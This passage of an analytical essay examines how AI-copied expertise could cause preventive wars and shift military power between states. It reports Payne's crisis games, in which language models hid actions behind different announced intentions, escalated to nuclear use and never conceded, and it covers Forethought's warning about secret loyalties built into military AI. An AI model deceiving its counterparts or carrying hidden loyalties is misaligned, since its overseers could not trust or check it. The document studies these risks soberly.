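| 0.34 | 1.23 | 1.23 | Almost indifferent |
| 0.50 | 1.23 | 1.09 | Fight |

The rival attacks if the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 30% to more than about 64%. If the jump is 50 percentage points, the rising state would be willing to give up the entire prize today to avoid a war, but the rival would still attack.

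The threshold depends heavily on how far ahead the states look. With only two periods, today's prize is about half of everything at stake, so the rising state has a lot to offer. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, uses a model in which the prize returns in every round. If each round is a year and a war destroys a tenth of everything the states would otherwise have had, a shift of only about five percentage points in one year is enough to cause a war, given the same chance of winning and the same weight on the future. A rise of 34 points spread evenly over ten years would stay below that threshold, but the same rise in a single year would be far above it.

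Powell himself doubts that power often shifts fast enough. A threatened state can spend more on its own forces, which offsets part of the shift. Slow training has also limited these shifts. The French ambassador who was willing to let Germany have a larger army in 1933 expected Germany to need at least six years to find the officers. Today the US Air Force needs five years to train a combat pilot, so a crash programme to train more would give a rival several years to react.

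Using AI to copy pilots' skills would remove the delay of training new pilots, but it would not produce aircraft or fuel. The danger is therefore probably greatest when a state already has the other inputs it needs. It might have thousands of drones in storage, or it might use the copies to attack computer networks, which takes computers and intelligence about the targets but few new weapons.

### What a rival can see

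Flying schools and call-ups are hard to hide. Germany trained some men secretly in the Soviet Union, but it could not have trained a whole army there, and Hitler announced conscription publicly in 1935. This visibility can help prevent war. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of a theory he developed with Alexandre Debs, argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not from economic growth. If a rival can see such an investment and would attack to stop it, a state has good reason not to begin. Preventive war over a military investment therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the state is making it.

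The two-period example shows how suspicion can lead to war. Suppose a state's rival cannot tell whether the state has a secret programme that would raise its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If the rival is sure there is no programme, the state can prevent a war by offering 0.69 of today's prize. Each ten percentage points of suspicion raises the necessary offer by 0.045. Once the rival thinks a programme is more than about 69% likely, even the whole prize is too little. A state with no programme has to make the same concessions if it is suspected, so it may gain from letting inspectors in.

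Copied experts could increase this kind of suspicion. A data centre that runs customer-service software one day might run network attackers the next, and would probably look the same in a satellite photograph. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists among the main uncertainties whether AI will make important scientific discoveries inside data centres with very little for outsiders to observe. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 came from tests of unreleased models.

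A good reply to this worry is that AI needs a great deal of hardware. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes this argument in a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could find out where most of them are. Inspectors could then ask the owners to account for their chips' use, and try to keep the unexplained share small. But Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside signs alone whether a data centre is doing military or civilian work.

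Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection that states may refuse closer inspection because it could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to examine algorithms, data and patterns of use to tell them apart. A rival may therefore know roughly how many copies another state could run, but not what those copies are doing.

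AI also fits poorly into Monteiro and Debs's account of military investment. Companies build data centres mainly to make money, and a threat of war from another state might not persuade them to give up the profits. A state could then gain military strength from commercial investment that its rivals could see but not deter.

Seeing a data centre does not make it easy to attack, however. Some strategists have proposed that rivals could deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point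 at which to attack. These difficulties make a planned preventive war less likely, but they do less to discourage sabotage or a cyberattack, which leaders might consider inexpensive and easy to deny.

### A million programmers

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company was about to release a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers and available "at the touch of a button". The scenario comes from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) says such a model might find and exploit weaknesses so well that one cyberattack could leave an enemy unable to strike back in the same way.

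A million such programmers would be about 160 times the size of the American Cyber Mission Force when it reached full size in 2018. The scenario is less remote than it was in 2025, since an AI agent has now completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. But Mitre posed it as a question for planners, not as a forecast, and running a million copies would take a lot of compute. Good programmers would still need ways into the right networks and intelligence on what to attack.

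How suddenly such a force appears may matter more than its final size. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind.

| | Gradual gains | Abrupt gains |
|---|---|---|
| What more resources bring | Steady improvement | A sudden jump in ability |
| Cost to the weaker side of waiting | Bearable | Possibly worse than the cost of a war |
| Weaker side's reason to attack | Weak | Much stronger |

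Both cases are examples of the commitment problem, with a small Δ in the gradual case and a large one in the abrupt case. Pruet and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which AI is extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in others. This seems closest to the evidence from 2026. AI has made sudden advances in codebreaking and network attack, while the software for uncrewed combat aircraft has taken years of testing.

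A sudden jump in AI capability need not cause an equally sudden jump in military power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared those forces to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Mitre told the Senate that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than having it first. Slow adoption gives rivals time to catch up, which makes preventive war less tempting. Slow adoption helps least in cyber operations, where an attacker may need only the software and some existing access.

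Fearon now argues that nuclear weapons would prevent the worst outcomes anyway. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that nobody can safely invade North Korea despite its tiny economy, and he expects this to remain true however good the invader's AI is. Copied experts would therefore do little to improve a state's chance of conquering a nuclear power, and the damage it would suffer in a war would remain enormous. AI would change this only if it could find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop them from reaching their targets. Nobody could test such a plan properly in advance, and the enemy could add decoys, move its weapons or disconnect their controls from outside networks.

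Pruet and colleagues are less sure that nuclear forces will stay safe. They imagine AI speeding up submarine-detection research tenfold from 2030, which would produce a century of normal progress by 2040. Fearon answers that states would find other ways to hide their weapons. They probably could, given time, but he accepts that trying to restore security could be dangerous. His argument also does not rule out smaller wars. AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear power did not consider worth a nuclear war, especially if the defender adopted AI later than the attacker.

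Leaders may act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, expects stability to depend less on how close a country is to very advanced AI than on how close its rivals think it is. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military value of its AI. He notes that AI companies have good reason to exaggerate, because bold claims attract investors.

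### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

If software replaces pilots, an enemy can shoot down an aircraft without killing anyone. In June 2019, when tensions were high, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large, expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to nobody being aboard. That is plausible, but one case cannot show what would have happened if Iran had killed a crew.

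The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with war games in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals a crisis in which an enemy had shot down an American military aircraft. He randomly told them either that it was a drone or that it had a crew, and kept the rest of the scenario the same. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft did. He also checked the findings with a survey experiment.

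The random assignment makes this good evidence that losing people changes how such teams respond. It is weaker evidence about how other countries would behave. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) noted that nobody knows whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. The games also began with the loss of only one aircraft. A force that relied on uncrewed aircraft might respond very differently to losing a hundred of them at the start of a war, even if nobody died.

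Drones may also cause more crises, because leaders are more willing to use them. Suppose a state sends crewed aircraft near a rival's border ten times a year, and each flight has a 2% chance of causing a serious crisis. It can expect one crisis every five years. If it sends drones 100 times a year, each with a 0.5% chance, it can expect one every two years, even though each flight is less risky. Lin-Greenberg expects drones to lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Copied pilots could strengthen both effects, since they would make flights cheaper and losses easier to replace.

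Drones can also signal less determination than crewed aircraft. Military Times describes another choice, between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some participants picked the B-2 because risking a crew showed that they were serious, and many teams asked to send both. A rival who thinks a state is risking only machines may push harder.

### Crisis games between language models

Lin-Greenberg studied how people respond to the loss of machines, while Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how AI systems behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

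Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
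|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

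GPT-5.2 was usually cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against another model, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won most of them. This resembles the commitment problem, since a player that expects to lose by waiting has more reason to gamble now. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios rather than assigning them at random, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

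Some games involved a rising power and a declining one. Payne reports that in every one of these games, the models wrote about acting before the balance shifted. This is weak support for the theory because the instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated that phrase in its reasoning. The models had probably also learned from books and articles about nuclear strategy.

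The games are better evidence about these AI systems than about governments. They had no human players for comparison, the states were fictional, and a model that started a nuclear war faced no real consequences. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results show that a model can seem restrained in one test and become very aggressive when the time limit changes, so an armed force should test an AI adviser under many kinds of pressure before relying on it.

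Games in which both sides used the same model also differed depending on the model. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and alerts. Each pair played only once, so the difference may partly be luck. If it is real, a crisis between two governments advised by the same system could be much calmer or much more dangerous depending on which system they used.

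## Who would gain and lose power

Common measures of national power count people, money and weapons, but mostly leave out how well a country uses them. If software can hold expertise, a country's supply of skill will depend partly on its chips and electricity, which are easier to count than good officers. The countries with the most chips would have an advantage, but they could lose it to rivals that adopt AI faster. Countries that rent AI expertise from an outside supplier could lose it suddenly if the supplier cut off access.

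### Counting power

Political scientists often measure a country's power with an index that averages its share of the world's population, city population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. Others use national income or the defence budget alone. A count of personnel gives a recruit the same weight as a veteran. By that measure, Japan's naval air service was far stronger at the end of 1943 than two years earlier, although most of its pilots were new.

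Analysts have some good reasons to leave skill out of estimates of military power. It has no common unit, and it isn't visible in satellite photographs, as tanks are. Many assume that richer countries have more skilled forces, which Beckley's results suggest is right on average. RAND's *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* does list human resources, alongside technology, enterprise, finance and natural resources.

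### A site with 200,000 agents

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Suppose a data centre can produce 10 million tokens a second and each agent needs 50 a second. The site can run 200,000 agents. They can work all 168 hours of the week, so each covers the hours of 4.2 people in forty-hour posts:

(10,000,000 ÷ 50) × (168 ÷ 40) = 200,000 × 4.2 = 840,000 posts

That is about 135 times the size of the American Cyber Mission Force in 2018. But this compares only hours worked, and an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person.

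Mistakes reduce the figure quickly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one error ruins it, and the software throws away every failed task.

| Chance of getting each step right | Tasks completed | Useful posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 840,000 |
| 98% | 67% | 560,000 |
| 95% | 36% | 300,000 |
| 90% | 12% | 100,000 |

Agents that noticed and repaired their own errors would lose less. They would lose much more if the software could not tell which tasks had failed, because people would then have to check them. Suppose a country has 6,000 qualified supervisors who can each check the work of five posts, or 30,000 posts in total. Running those posts would take less than 4% of the site's capacity, so a second data centre would add nothing.

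Pruet and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers, propose two measures that would help with such comparisons. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or other useful output, at a given quality. Quality matters because a million tokens from a weak model may not solve a problem that a strong model could. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when that capacity is available. It resembles the lead time for training specialists.

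Suppose one country can produce 100 million tokens a second, but private companies own the computers and need 90 days to switch them to military work. Its rival can produce 20 million a second but needs only five days to switch. If both start on the same day and produce no military tokens until the switch is complete, the rival will have produced more of them in total until about day 111. The larger country might therefore lose a short war, even though it would win a long competition.

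Neither measure shows what a country can do with the output. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which in a single day could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. In February 2026 they judged that output on that scale could not yet transform a nation's power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had found the right methods. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem of using so much output remains.

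### States rich in compute

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China had about 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that the American company Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

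Large Chinese data centres also lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that this will rise to 141,000 in early 2028. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, calculate that the site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

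Huawei's main problem now is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and later it will be the performance of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia exaggerates the gap between China and the United States, because other Chinese companies also make chips and many use Nvidia's. According to Li (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026), Chinese chips now make up more than half of China's market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models.

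Chinese developers have also stayed close to American ones by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips abroad, and training their models on the output of stronger ones (distillation). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026, and suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

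Much of this lead depends on American policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A trade decision could not increase a country's supply of pilots as quickly if each pilot takes five years to train.

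More compute probably helps most with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares two ways to look for a new codebreaking method. Six experts might cost a million dollars to produce one promising idea in a year, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI idea would be worth testing even if it were about three million times less likely to succeed than one from the experts. The comparison understates the cost of discovery, since the successful attack on HAWK took about $100,000 of computing. But it shows why a state with plenty of compute might find weaknesses that another state's many mathematicians had missed.

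A small advantage in compute could also matter a great deal in planning. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, which are moves that look good until their drawbacks appear several decisions later. If a supply route becomes a trap after eight decisions, a planner who can look six decisions ahead will take it, while one who can look eight ahead will avoid it. Extra compute has little value here unless it lets the planner look far enough ahead to see the trap.

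Some military tasks need little compute. A cheap module can guide a Ukrainian drone to its target, and having a thousand times more chips would not let a country guide each drone a thousand times better. Compute-rich states therefore probably have the largest advantage in codebreaking, network attack and weapons research, and a much smaller one in fighting with cheap machines.

### Small and ageing populations

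Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, expects AI to appeal to rich countries with few people or high wages. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he gives Australia, Canada, Israel and many European countries as examples. Several struggle to recruit soldiers, and AI would let them make up the shortfall by spending money. An ageing country would also benefit, since it has fewer young people to recruit each year.

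Whether such a country gains on its rivals depends on whether agents assist specialists or work alone. Suppose it has 10,000 specialists and its rival has 40,000. If agents make every specialist five times as productive, the rival keeps its advantage of four to one. If agents can work alone and each country adds enough of them to fill 50,000 posts, the totals are 60,000 and 90,000, and the advantage falls to 1.5 to one. The larger country could restore its advantage by buying more compute, but the smaller one would then be competing with money and electricity instead of specialists it lacks.

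The evidence so far fits the first case better in most fields. Ukraine's guided drones still need crews, and the Army's cyber teams use AI agents alongside people. A small country would still need mechanics, infantry and people to hold territory. Its best prospects are in air defence, intelligence and cyber operations, where much of the work already relies on machines and data.

### Armies that avoid becoming skilled

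Armies that are badly trained only because they are poor probably have the most to gain from expertise that AI can copy, since they have the least of their own. This may not be true of armies whose governments keep them unskilled on purpose.

Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers who fear a coup often limit their militaries' skill because an officer who can win battles can also seize the capital. Earlier research had suggested that such rulers would instead encourage expertise, because experts would understand how risky a coup is. Talmadge's examples include Iraq for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under military government from 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. Fear of a coup can outweigh even a serious foreign threat, since a coup may remove a ruler in hours while a war usually leaves some time to adapt.

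Talmadge describes four kinds of policy that do the damage. Software could make up for some of them better than others.

| Policy | What a ruler who fears a coup does | How much software could help |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Removes officers who prove too capable | Partly, by doing planning and staff work |
| Training | Bans live firing and limits large exercises | A lot for drones, less for infantry |
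| Command | Makes headquarters approve small decisions | Only if the ruler lets software decide |
| Information | Stops officers sharing reports and punishes bad news | Little, because false reports mislead software too |

Such a ruler might accept skilled software more readily than skilled officers, because a program that plans an offensive well does not win the loyalty of the troops or have friends in the palace guard. If the ruler trusted it, the army could become more capable without becoming more dangerous to the government. With such a program, for example, Saddam Hussein could have had well-planned offensives without needing skilled generals.

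But somebody has to install, update and supervise the software, and those people could become a new threat to the ruler. A ruler who does not trust generals may not trust engineers either, and could split them into rival teams, forbid them to share data or insist on approving every change. These policies would make the software less effective, just as they do the army.

Talmadge's theory also explains why some authoritarian armies fight well. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, and finds that regimes that don't seriously fear coups can adopt the effective methods people often associate with democracies. These regimes could probably use AI well too. The largest gains may therefore go to poor, well-organised armies that want skill but lack the time or money to train people.

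### Latecomers and open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A latecomer that downloads the weights avoids most of the development cost. Generous and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models were not far behind those of the leading companies. Horowitz points out that a trained system needs far less computing power to run than to train, although running hundreds of thousands of agents still takes a large data centre.

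Gilli and Gilli (2019) make a strong case in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that military imitation is harder than it looks. They compare two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, but China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite globalisation and large-scale computer espionage.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every additional part can interfere with others. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Engineers learn to avoid such problems through years of testing and cannot always explain their choices, so a spy who steals the drawings does not get that experience.

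The imitator also needs the right laboratories, machine tools and workers, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Civilian factories are less useful for making weapons than they were in the world wars, when carmakers could switch to aircraft engines. American shipyard workers need six to eight years to approach full productivity.

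AI weakens part of this argument. A model's weights can hold skill that its makers could not write down, and anyone who has the weights can use that skill without understanding it, much as the Wrens at Bletchley used Turing's method. Distillation can copy some of the skill without the weights, by training another model on the first model's outputs. But a model downloaded from the internet has probably not learned what the engineers who built the F-22 knew from experience and kept private. Its user would also still need equipment such as a wind tunnel and an accurate milling machine.

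Latecomers should therefore catch up faster in work that consists mostly of software, such as network attack, than in building submarines and fighter engines. They would still have to adapt an open model to military tasks and test it. Their enemies could also download the same model and take their time looking for faults in it.

### Invention and adoption

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but did not gain the most from it. It was the best in the world at battleship warfare, and it saw carriers mainly as a way to find targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval war. Horowitz uses this case to argue that the country that adopts a technology best often gains more than the one that invents it.

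His theory, adoption capacity, is based on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Costly innovations favour rich states. Innovations that threaten an organisation's main task or its most respected people can favour newcomers, because established forces resist them. An air force can easily accept software that sorts drone video, but replacing fighters with swarms of cheap drones is much harder when fighter pilots run the service.

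In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects most military uses of AI to spread quickly because companies and universities worldwide work on the underlying technology. Knowing that a rival has solved a problem can also help others solve it, even without knowing how the rival did it. Specialised military systems, such as software that helps a general run a complicated battle, should spread more slowly because armed forces would develop them in secret.

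He was writing about narrow systems that each did one thing. He made an exception for a general system that could write other programs and work in many fields, and he thought the first country to have one would gain a substantial advantage. The leading models of 2026 do both to a considerable extent, so part of his reassurance may no longer apply. But a lead of three to nine months is short by military standards.

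Suppose one country gets a new AI model today and its armed forces take 36 months to adopt it. A rival gets an equally good model nine months later and takes 18 months to adopt it. The rival has its model in service 27 months from today, nine months before the first country. A short lead in getting a model matters more when adoption takes days, as it might in a cyberattack.

This is the main reason to doubt that chip counts will predict who wins. It is also a reason for concern in the United States, which has the most compute but also a large, successful military with a great deal to change. China may find adoption easier because the Communist Party directs both the companies and the army. But China's armed forces have little recent combat experience, and Horowitz thinks American combat data could be more useful for training military systems than the data China collects on its huge population.

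### Experts who can leave

Afghanistan's air force had trained pilots and modern aircraft but depended on foreign contractors to keep many of them flying. Afghan mechanics could do much of the maintenance on their older, Soviet-designed helicopters, but contractors did most of it on the American Black Hawks replacing those helicopters. In its 2020 agreement with the Taliban, the United States promised to withdraw its contractors as well as its troops, and most of the contractors left in the spring and summer of 2021.

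Afghan crews then had to fly more missions with less maintenance, just as the Taliban advanced, and more of their aircraft became unfit to fly. Advising mechanics by video was a poor substitute for having contractors there. Losing the contractors was only one reason the government fell that August. The Taliban had also been murdering pilots, and many soldiers surrendered or went home. In squadrons whose helicopters could not take off, however, another pilot would have been little use, so by the bottleneck test the limit there was maintenance.

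A state that rents AI experts from abroad would take a similar risk. It could lose them much faster, because a company can close an account in seconds, while contractors need weeks to leave. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A foreign government could also order a company to do so, perhaps on the first day of a war.

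Even strong states can depend on suppliers they do not fully control. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk while its model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. The US government can put far more pressure on an American company than Afghanistan could put on its contractors, but it still could not assume the company would agree.

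An open model on a country's own computers is safer than a rented one, because nobody can take back a file that others have already copied. The country would probably have to accept a somewhat weaker model, and would still need foreign chips to replace its own as they wore out. Many small states may decide that a better rented model is worth the risk. Renting would make them stronger militarily, but it would also give their supplier power over them.

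### People who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan, and technicians can fail to turn up for work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on rulers' power if a leader replaced such people with systems loyal to one person.

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 commanders and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is

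0.9²⁰ = 12%

If one person can direct all 20 units through software, and that person is as likely to refuse as any commander, the chance that all 20 obey rises to 90%. Real commanders influence one another, so the difference would usually be smaller. An order may also be carried out despite a few refusals, and many armies have obeyed terrible orders. Still, a ruler who has to persuade 20 people is more likely to face a refusal than one who has to persuade a single person.

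Replacing skilled people with AI could protect a ruler from a coup or help someone else carry one out. Forethought warns that developers could give military systems a secret loyalty that every copy would share. It also notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The warning mostly concerns AI that is better than the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, and armed forces do not yet have such robots. But well before then, a government could weaken the check that skilled people place on it by automating the analysts who choose targets or the staff who draft orders.

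Developers could also train military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and each copy might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. That protection would depend on who controlled the training and whether anyone else could inspect it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would also reduce the risk that all the systems share a fault. A ruler who wanted complete control would have reason to object to these rules, so they would need to be in place while the ruler still depended on people who could insist on them.
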